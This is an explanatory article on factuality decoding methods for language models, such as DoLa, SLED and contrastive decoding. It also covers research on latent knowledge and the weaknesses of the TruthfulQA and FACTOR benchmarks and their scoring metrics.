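# Factuality decoding methods for language models

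## How a model chooses its next token, and why it may know more than it says

Factuality decoding methods change how a trained language model picks each next word so that its answers agree with the facts more often. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and decoding is the last step, which turns the numbers the model has computed into words. The methods correct the model's choices using computations inside the model, a weaker model, or a comparison of several of the model's own answers. They do not change the model's weights (the parameters set by training) or look anything up in a database.

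Language models often state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. A model makes some of these errors about facts it gets right when the question is worded differently, which is why decoding looked like a promising place to intervene. DoLa contrasts a model's final layer with an early one, and SLED moves the output toward an estimate built from all the layers. Both methods assume that a model has learned more facts than its ordinary output expresses.

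### From scores to a word

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / τ)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting that is 1 by default. The probabilities of all possible next tokens form the next-token distribution.

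Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, use the question "What is the capital of British Columbia?", where the correct answer, Victoria, competes with the better-known Vancouver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary held only three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 1 | at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 3.0 | 0.727 | 0.592 | 0.484 |
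| Victoria | 2.5 | 0.268 | 0.359 | 0.377 |
| Toronto | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.139 |

Greedy decoding, the usual baseline for factuality methods, always picks the most probable token. It picks "Vancouver" at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at τ = 1 it would produce "Victoria" about 36 times in 100. Lowering the temperature makes sampling pick the most probable token more often, and raising it spreads the draws more evenly across tokens.

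Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Vancouver's logit is 0.5 higher than Victoria's, so adding more than 0.5 to Victoria's changes the greedy answer to Victoria. The hard part is finding such a correction without already knowing which city is right. The correction's position in the answer also matters, because the model reads each chosen token before choosing the next, and a wrong start can determine the rest of the answer.

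### Reading a prediction from any layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each position in the text the model carries a running vector, the hidden state. Every layer reads this vector, together with information from earlier positions, and adds an update to it:

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + updateₙ

After the final layer, N, a matrix known as the output head converts h_N into one logit per token. The hidden state has the same length at every layer, so the same matrix can also be applied to hₙ for any early layer n, usually after the model's last normalisation step. Softmax then gives an early-exit distribution, the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. This distribution can differ informatively from the final one. In an arithmetic problem from Rashtchian and Juan, six toys cost 10 tokens each with a 10%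 discount. After "6 x 10", the final layer favours "=", which omits the discount, while many intermediate layers favour another "x", which allows "0.9" to follow.

Two standard measures express how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when P and Q are equal and depends on which of them comes first.
- Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q, so that the order no longer matters.

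When P puts all its probability on one correct token, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability Q assigns to that token. For Victoria at τ = 1, this is about 1.02.

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) found that the final layer's predictions were closer to the true continuation than any early layer's, although the toy example might suggest the opposite. The test used 200 true claims and three Llama 2 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and measured closeness by KL divergence. If early layers help, it must be through how the prediction changes from layer to layer, since their own predictions are worse on average.

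### What a model "knows" and what it "tells"

Zhang and colleagues explain the premise of factuality decoding by comparing a model's output distribution with the real-world distribution. Training pushes the first toward the second, as the training data represent it. When someone later asks a question, the output distribution ("what the LLM tells") may still favour a falsehood, even though the model contains the right fact as latent knowledge ("what the model knows"). A decoding method has no access to the true distribution at that point, so it has to estimate it from the latent knowledge and adjust the logits accordingly. Because latent knowledge may itself be wrong, Zhang and colleagues blend it into the output distribution instead of replacing the output distribution with it.

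The claim that a model knows more than it says is hard to test, because there is no obvious way to measure what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by collecting many candidate answers to a question and calculating the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The result depends on the scoring method. External methods may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods may also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks the answers better than every external one.

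The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions and answer questions) with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The roughly 1,700 questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, added the correct answer if the model had never produced it, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was correct. The internal method was a probe, a simple linear classifier that estimates from the hidden state whether an answer is correct. The external methods were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

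The probe beat every external method in all twelve combinations of model and question type. Its relative advantage over the best external method averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

In one of their cases, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, presumably because BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", came out near zero. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones, but a decoding method would have had to make up a difference of about 4.1 in log-probability just to bring "Volvo" level with "BMW", compared with 0.5 in the Vancouver example. So a model can have latent knowledge that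 a small adjustment to its token probabilities would not bring out. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had been added to the candidates by hand, but no one can do that when the model is in use.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to a separate set of about 2,000 questions of the same types, while the external scores had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues also left out larger models because of the cost.

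Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied much larger models by testing only their behaviour, not their hidden states. Their benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having encoded a fact if, in most attempts, it can complete the original passage or answer a question placed after it. It counts as knowing the fact only if it also answers four questions asked without the passage, two of which give the fact's object and ask for its subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that such models could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded.

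The gap was widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, but it recalled only 84.6% of the encoded facts from the first group and 63.3% from the second. The definitions of "encoded" and "recalled" both make the measured gap larger, however. The passage of about 100 words before the missing fact may help a model guess it, and a model that fails one of the four questions about a fact is counted as not recalling it.

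### How much of the gap is really hidden

Several later studies find that hidden states add little once the comparison uses the output properly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. It answered "YES" every time, which is exactly chance accuracy. A probe on its hidden states nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. (AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

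This case of hidden knowledge is less dramatic than it looks, because the difference between the "YES" and "NO" logits already separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.887. The model favored "YES" so strongly that the difference never fell below zero. Moving the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's remaining advantage over the logits was 0.008.

This does not refute the Volvo case, because Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and a constant lean toward "True" raises every candidate's score without changing their order. Villuri and colleagues also used synthetic logic and maze problems, where the model works out the answer from the prompt rather than recalling a fact. But their result shows that we can learn little about decoding from a probe's success unless someone has checked what the logits already contain.

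Work on error detection has found similar results. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a detector based on outputs raised its AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596 across two models and two tasks. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt, and 2.5 points worse on obscure items. The paper's explanation is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model does not need to represent. In contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model fitted to a language model's hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text output, in language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. However,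 the hidden states might carry general information about a region's wealth, from which the linear model can infer the statistics.

The evidence suggests that models have latent knowledge of the answers to a minority of factual questions, but not that they usually encode the right answer when they output a wrong one. Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it, since a sign that "Vancouver" is doubtful may not identify Victoria as the right answer.

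### Three sources of a false answer

A model that says Vancouver is the capital of British Columbia may never have learned the capital. It may have learned the wrong one from inaccurate training data, which Rashtchian and Juan list among the causes of hallucination. Or it may have learned that the capital is Victoria and still give the more common answer a higher score. An accuracy figure does not distinguish between these cases.

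Decoding can correct an error only when the model has learned the right fact but doesn't output it. If the model never learned the fact, changing the token scores can't supply it, and a different answer will at best be a lucky guess or "I don't know". If the model has learned a falsehood, a method that brings the output closer to what the model has learned will reinforce the error.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, showed that the distinction matters in practice. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled, and as ignorant if it never did. They then changed the prompts, for instance by starting them with wrong answers to other questions, and this caused errors in 4–24% of the cases where the model knew the answer. Adding an instruction to be factual and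 precise corrected 9–51% of those errors, but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors made from ignorance. Some recovery was to be expected in the first group, because the altered prompts had caused those errors.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) offers an explanation for why a model may choose a more common answer over the correct one. When two sets of statements in the training data share some words and one set is much more frequent, the shared words can trigger that set's answer and suppress the detail that pointed to the rarer one. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40–70% of wrong answers named an entity more popular than the correct one. This alone does not show whether the model ranked the correct fact lower or lacked it, because a model that lacks the fact may also fall back on a famous name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the same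 tendency in multiple-choice questions. Popularity may not be the only cause. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), facts that a model learns on one task often fail to transfer to another, so a model can have a fact and still not use it to answer a particular kind of question.

A model can answer wrongly even when it gives substantial probability to first tokens that could begin a correct answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all such tokens. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the total was at least 0.2 for 16–47% of wrong answers, and this share grew with model size. In one example, the possible beginnings of "Saint Basil's Cathedral", including "Saint", "St" and "C", had a combined probability of 0.501. Greedy decoding still chose "Mos", the start of a different answer, because it was the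 most probable single token, at 0.312.

Those percentages overstate what the models knew. In roughly 80% of the cases, the first token was right but the answer went wrong afterwards. For example, "Adam" continued as "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. Giving "Adam" a high probability is weak evidence that a model knew anything about Smith. Cases like "Mos", where the model chose a wrong first token despite giving the right answer substantial probability, made up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

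In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer. In 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. But the first token also makes the answer easier to guess, just as a person told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" can guess Paris. To account for this, they compared correct starts with wrong ones of the same answer type and similar prior probability. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would be 50%, so part of the effect reflects what the models had learned.

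Finding that start without help was much harder. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and score the results itself. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate, but accuracy rose only about as much as with beam search, a standard method that extends several partial answers at once. The model usually continued its own wrong start with more confidence than the correct one. Sok and colleagues conclude that the choice needs evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document. Factuality decoding methods try to find a better signal without such evidence.

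## The benchmarks and what their scores measure

Papers on factuality decoding mostly report results on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and FACTOR. TruthfulQA consists of questions that have a popular but false answer. FACTOR consists of passages, each with one true continuation and three false ones.

### Questions that invite a falsehood

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model assigns high probability because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

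The researchers tried their first questions on this model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The best model they evaluated was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. But when the researchers changed one to three words to make ordinary trivia questions, for instance by asking about mops instead of broomsticks, larger models did better. This suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the form of the questions, caused most of the errors.

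The design suits factuality decoding because a model that repeats a superstition has probably also read the correction. However, a higher score does not always mean that the model has recalled a fact. Rashtchian and Juan use one of the questions as an example: what happens if you step into a lit fireplace and state a location? The model only has to answer literally (you get burned) instead of continuing a story about magic, which is a different problem from recalling that Victoria is the capital of British Columbia.

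### Truthful and informative answers

In the free-form version of TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer and a judge labels it for truthfulness and informativeness. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" asserts nothing, so it gets the full truth score of 1.0. If the question has an answer, the same reply gets only 0.1 for informativeness, which is below the 0.5 cut-off and so counts as uninformative. Lin and colleagues made this choice partly because they saw no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it declines to give.

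Truthfulness alone is therefore easy to raise. A model with only 60 million parameters was truthful on 58.0% of the questions, almost the same as the best GPT-3 result, but only 8.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative, against 21.4% for GPT-3. The standard prompt also includes an example of declining to answer. One of its six sample questions asks for the square root of a banana, and the answer given is "I have no comment." A decoding method that makes this phrase more likely will look more truthful. In Sun (2026), *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's scores, raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93% on 100 questions. But the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 61%, and the share that were both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 57%.

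Most papers use Truth\*Info, or %Both, to mean the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. Multiplying the separate percentages for truthful and informative answers gives a different number, because the truthful answers are often the uninformative ones. For the best GPT-3 result, the product is 36.8%, while the actual share is 21.4%. This difference may have affected published comparisons. In the main results of *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the Truth\*Info figures for contrastive decoding match the product to one decimal place at all three model sizes, while the figures for DoLa and ordinary decoding are lower than their products. If the contrastive decoding figures are products, they probably overstate that method's results.

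Human grading is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a GPT-3 model as a judge. Its labels matched human labels on 80–96% of answers, depending on the model and prompt that produced them, and it tended to mark long, qualified answers as false. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) used only the multiple-choice version because OpenAI no longer offers the models this judge needs. Other researchers have switched to newer judge models, and whether a method appears to help can depend on which judge they use.

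The reference answers also introduce error. After checks by two outsiders, Lin and colleagues estimated that informed readers would disagree with 2–6% of their evaluations. They warned that this alone could explain very small differences between models.

### MC1, MC2 and MC3

In the usual multiple-choice test, the model writes nothing and never sees the options side by side. Researchers append each reference answer to the question separately and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

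s(a) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

A question usually has several true answers, T, and several false ones, F. Three scores compare them, defined here as in *CHAIR* (2025), a paper on a classifier that ranks candidate answers:

- MC1 is 1 if the best true answer scores higher than every false answer, and 0 otherwise.
- MC2 is the share of probability that goes to the true answers: Σ_{a∈T} exp s(a) / Σ_{a∈T∪F} exp s(a).
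- MC3 is the fraction of the true answers that score higher than every false answer.

All three are then averaged over the questions. Suppose that a question has two true answers, with log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and a false one at −11. The first true answer beats the false one and the second does not, so MC1 is 1 and MC3 is 0.5. MC2 is (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²) / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹ + e⁻¹²), or about 0.76. The table shows what happens when every score is multiplied by the same number, both here and in a case where the false answer comes first:

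| Case | True answers | False answer | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer ranked first | −10, −12 | −11 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| The same, doubled | −20, −24 | −22 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| False answer ranked first | −11, −12 | −10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The same, halved | −5.5, −6 | −5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Rescaling never changes the order of the answers, so MC1 and MC3 stay the same. MC2 rises from 0.76 to 0.88, although the model is no better at telling true from false. When a false answer is on top, flattening the scores also raises MC2, so a model that is often wrong can gain on MC2 through flattening alone.

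This matters for decoding methods because many of them subtract or amplify log-probabilities, which changes the spread of the scores as a side effect. The scale can also be arbitrary. *CHAIR*, for example, multiplies its classifier's scores by 300 before computing MC2, and reports that this factor has no effect on MC1 or MC3. Da Silva and colleagues found that part of DoLa's reported gain came from a similar scoring choice, the omission of a final softmax. A rise in MC2 is therefore weak evidence unless MC1 or MC3 rises too.

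With MC1 and MC3, by contrast, a tiny change in one answer's score can flip the result for a whole question. Chuang and colleagues describe MC1 as a "winner takes all" metric that is more sensitive to fluctuations. An MC1 score of 30% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Definitions also vary between papers. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) describes MC2 as the share of questions on which the true answers together get more probability than the false ones, and MC3 as the share on which every true answer scores higher than every false one. Under those definitions, the first row of the table would have an MC2 of 1 and an MC3 of 0.

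Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA to be used without tuning, and for their own baselines they ruled out adjusting prompts or settings on its questions. Researchers testing decoding methods often do adjust settings on them. For DoLa, Chuang and colleagues split the questions in two and used the MC3 score on one half to choose which range of layers to use on the other. This keeps the test questions separate, but the settings are still fitted to questions about misconceptions and may not suit other questions.

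### FACTOR

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, built FACTOR to test a model on facts chosen from a body of text, instead of on whatever the model happens to write. They took one sentence from each document as the true completion and all the text before it as the prefix. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, then wrote false variants with small edits. For example, one passage about a judge ends with "he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985", and a false variant changes the year to 1987. Automatic filters removed variants that did not contradict the original or were much less fluent, and three of the rest became the alternatives.

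The model is correct if it gives the true completion a higher mean log-probability per token than each of the three false ones, so guessing would score 25%. The benchmark has 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news articles and 236 from expert-written questions with long answers. Most decoding papers use the first two sets.

FACTOR averages an answer's token scores and TruthfulQA sums them, which can change which answer scores highest. An answer of ten tokens at −1 each has a sum of −10, and one of five tokens at −1.5 each has a sum of −7.5, so the shorter answer has the higher sum even though the longer one has the higher mean. A decoding method that lowers every token's score by a similar amount therefore favours short answers on TruthfulQA, whether or not they are true.

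A high FACTOR score seems to go with more factual writing. Muhlgay and colleagues annotated 1,200 generated completions by hand, using models that FACTOR and perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts text) ranked in opposite orders. FACTOR's ranking matched the factuality of the text better than perplexity's. However, in a sample of FACTOR's alternatives from the Wikipedia set, 97.6% were false, as intended, but only 87.4% were self-consistent, so a model could reject some without knowing the fact.

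Muhlgay and colleagues also made sure that none of the models they tested had trained on the source texts. Later models may have trained on these texts and remember the original sentences. Newer, larger models also score higher, which leaves less room for a decoding method to improve the results. In tests by Da Silva and colleagues, ordinary decoding scored 58% on the news set with the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and 85% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

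### Why reasoning tests appear too

Many of the same papers report results on StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K, school mathematics problems. Chuang and colleagues used both for DoLa, and later work such as *DeLTa* (2025) kept them so that results could be compared. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a decoding method acts on dozens of tokens in a row and any errors it introduces can accumulate. In the DoLa experiments, contrastive decoding raised the truthfulness of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA from 38.8% to 55.3%, but cut its GSM8K accuracy from 16.7% to 9.1%. A gain on GSM8K is weak evidence of better recall of stored facts, because the problems supply the numbers.

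### Passing TruthfulQA without reading the question

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post on work by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden. The tree eliminates any option that implies another, since it cannot be the only correct answer, then picks the odd one out among the remaining options, which is usually right. For a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", the options "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" imply each other, so neither can be the single correct answer. When a language model was used to apply these rules, the method reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

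In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. It has 790 pairs, because 27 of the original questions had no suitable false answer. Evans and colleagues argue that earlier results are probably still valid, since nearly all models score higher on the new version, whereas models that exploited the extra options should have done better on the old one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing alone gives 50% with two options and much less with five. A better reason to think decoding papers avoided the problem is that they usually score each answer separately, so the model never sees a list in which to find the odd one out.

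The two-option version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the answer pairs without the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the pairs held back for testing. Some of this accuracy may come from real knowledge, since a model can recognise a well-known myth without seeing the question.

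In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple linear classifier only six surface features, such as the number of negations, hedging words and answer length, so that it could not rely on knowledge. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly unavoidable, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth.

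Scoring answers separately does not protect against this second kind of shortcut. A decoding method that makes "No" or "Nothing" more likely at the start of an answer would score higher on TruthfulQA without drawing on any additional facts. Namjoo and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a subset of 476 pairs on which their classifier does barely better than chance. On this subset, 14 open-weight models rank in nearly the same order as on the full set (rank correlation 0.915). The shortcut is therefore unlikely to determine which of two quite different models scores higher, but it could still explain a gain of a few points from changing how a single model decodes.

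### Newer factual benchmarks

Several decoding papers add tests of ordinary factual recall. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) includes TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two older sets of short factual questions, and *LayerCake* (2025) adds HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Most of these questions do not depend on a misconception, so they are closer to the British Columbia case. Sun used TriviaQA together with HaluEval QA, which contains pairs of correct and hallucinated answers. HaluEval QA has a worse shortcut than TruthfulQA when a model has to choose between the provided answers, because the hallucinated ones average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

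*HalluLens* (2025) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated and recommends replacing them with SimpleQA, a harder set of short questions from OpenAI. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, meant for models without search or other tools. It would suit factuality decoding well because it tests only what a model has stored, but there seem to be no published results for a factuality decoding method on it. As recently as July 2026, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) evaluated a new variant of DoLa only on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and FACTOR.

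## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding runs a strong and a weak language model side by side and picks the token whose probability is highest in the strong model relative to the weak one. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Contrastive Decoding* to improve the fluency and coherence of long generated texts rather than their factuality. Many factuality methods, including DoLa, have since adopted this subtraction. Language models tend to repeat themselves when they always pick the most probable text and to drift off topic when they sample. These faults are worse in small models, so subtracting a small model's scores from a large model's should remove some of them.

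### The formula and the plausibility constraint

Li and colleagues call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. Each token x gets the score

score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The table applies this to the question about the capital of British Columbia, with invented probabilities for both models:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Score |
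|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.592 | 0.75 | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Victoria | 0.359 | 0.15 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Toronto | 0.049 | 0.10 | 0.49 | −0.71 |

Greedy decoding with the expert alone would pick Vancouver, but the contrast picks Victoria because the expert gives it a higher probability than the amateur does. This result depends on the amateur's probabilities. If the amateur gave Victoria 0.40 and Vancouver 0.50, the ratios would be 0.90 and 1.18, and the contrast would also pick Vancouver. The score measures how the two models differ, and they may differ for reasons other than the expert's better knowledge.

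The ratio also doesn't reflect how probable a token is. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the expert and 0.00001 in the amateur has a ratio of 100. It would score higher than a token with 0.9 in the expert and 0.8 in the amateur, whose ratio is 1.125, even though it is 900 times less likely under the expert. Li and colleagues found real cases of this, including one where the meaningless token "Net-Message" got the highest score because its probability was about 3 in a billion in the expert and far less in the amateur. The opposite problem arises when both models are right. After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the obvious ending of "unicorn" gets a contrastive score close to zero.

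To prevent both problems, Li and colleagues added a plausibility constraint. The method may choose only from the tokens in the set

V = { x : p_expert(x) ≥ β · max_w p_expert(w) }

and every other token gets a score of minus infinity. They set β to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability. In the example with 0.9 and 0.001, the threshold is 0.09 and the improbable token drops out. Once the top token has a probability above about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, and the contrast has no effect at all. This keeps "unicorn" intact.

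The method doesn't work without this rule. When Li and colleagues removed it in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, the text's MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human writing from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The constraint also limits which factual errors the contrast can correct. In the Volvo B58 example, "BMW" had a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. If the first tokens of these names had about the same probabilities, the threshold would be 0.076, and "Volvo" would be excluded however strongly the contrast favoured it. A smaller β would include it, along with many implausible tokens.

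### What makes a useful amateur

Li and colleagues tested the method by giving models the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories and having them write the next 256 tokens. The amateur was the smallest model in the expert's family, such as a 125-million-parameter OPT model for a 13-billion-parameter expert. Human raters compared the results with text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens. They preferred the contrastive decoding text 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The OPT amateur added little computation because it has about 1% of the expert's parameters.

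A larger gap in size between expert and amateur gave better text. When both were the same model, there was nothing to contrast, and the output became very repetitive. But an amateur can also be too weak. When Li and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, MAUVE fell to 0.73. A good amateur makes the same mistakes as the expert, but more often. Many of a trigram model's errors are ones the expert would never make, so subtracting them helps little.

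The method also gave worse results than ordinary beam search on summarisation, where the amateur was a small summarising model. According to Li and colleagues, this is because the outputs that are most probable under both models are already good, so the contrast penalises good text.

Contrastive decoding could help or hurt factual question answering. Li and colleagues expected the contrast to favour facts that the expert had learned and the amateur had not. In their example, the expert gave the correct continuation "1961" a probability of only 0.1, behind words it had already used, and the contrast ranked it first. But when the amateur has also learned the answer, the subtraction lowers the answer's score, as it does with a good summary.

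### Contrastive decoding on factual questions

Chuang and colleagues ran contrastive decoding as a baseline for DoLa. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the amateur and three larger LLaMA models as experts, and set β to 0.1. In the table, the percentage before each arrow is for ordinary decoding and the one after it is for contrastive decoding. The fourth column is the percentage of truthful answers minus the percentage of refusals ("I have no comment"), which assumes that the judge model counted every refusal as truthful.

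| Expert | Truthful | Refusals | Truthful without refusals | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 38.8 → 55.3 | 6.7 → 20.3 | 32.1 → 35.0 | 66.6 → 60.3 | 16.7 → 9.1 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 81.5 | 38.1 → 62.7 | 24.4 → 18.8 | 69.9 → 66.7 | 33.8 → 28.4 |
| 65B | 50.2 → 75.0 | 19.1 → 44.6 | 31.1 → 30.4 | 70.5 → 70.5 | 51.2 → 44.0 |

Truthfulness rose by 16 to 25 points, but most of the increase came from refusals. The 33B model refused to answer 62.7% of the questions. The share it answered truthfully fell from 24.4% to 18.8%, and the share it answered falsely fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. This trade-off may be useful where a refusal does less harm than a false answer, but it isn't evidence that the model recalled more facts. Sun saw a similar result in an instruction-tuned model.

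Chuang and colleagues suspect the refusals come from a difference in how well the models follow instructions. The 33B model is better than the 7B model at acting on the sample refusal in the prompt, and subtracting the 7B model amplifies this difference along with any difference in knowledge.

The improvement mostly disappeared in the multiple-choice tests, where the model can't refuse. MC1 fell from 28.3% to 24.4% for the 13B model and from 30.8% to 29.3% for the 65B model, but rose from 31.7% to 33.0% for the 33B model. The changes on the two FACTOR sets ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

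Reasoning mostly got worse. Chuang and colleagues explain that the 7B model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting it removes part of what the larger model does well. They then tried other amateur models on GSM8K, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, including some pruned models. The smallest ones generally lowered accuracy less, but most scores were no better than with ordinary decoding. The 33B expert's best score was 34.9%, compared with 33.8% without contrast. These amateurs also came from different model families, so they differed in more than size.

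Results with newer models are more mixed. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, contrasted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 8-billion-parameter version, both instruction-tuned. MC1 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, rose from 49.6% to 57.8%, a much larger gain than for any LLaMA model. But accuracy fell on all three tests of ordinary recall: from 74.8% to 72.8% on TriviaQA, from 40.1% to 36.2% on Natural Questions, and from 40.6% to 37.0% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. One possible reason is that the 8B model answers 57% of the TriviaQA questions correctly by itself, so the contrast often penalizes correct answers that both models favor.

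In the same experiment, contrastive decoding also raised the share of free-form TruthfulQA answers judged truthful and informative from 66.5% to 76.4%, but the whole gain came from how the judge scored refusals. The model refused to answer 52% of the questions under contrastive decoding, yet the judge rated 88% of all its answers informative, so it must have rated refusals as informative on at least 40% of the questions. Gema and colleagues also report scores with the refusals left out. These scores imply that the share of all questions that received a truthful and informative answer other than a refusal was 34.9% with ordinary decoding and 35.0% with contrastive decoding.

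*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) raises the same doubt about what such gains mean in models that process images. It concludes that contrastive decoding changes how these models answer but doesn't make them invent fewer objects.

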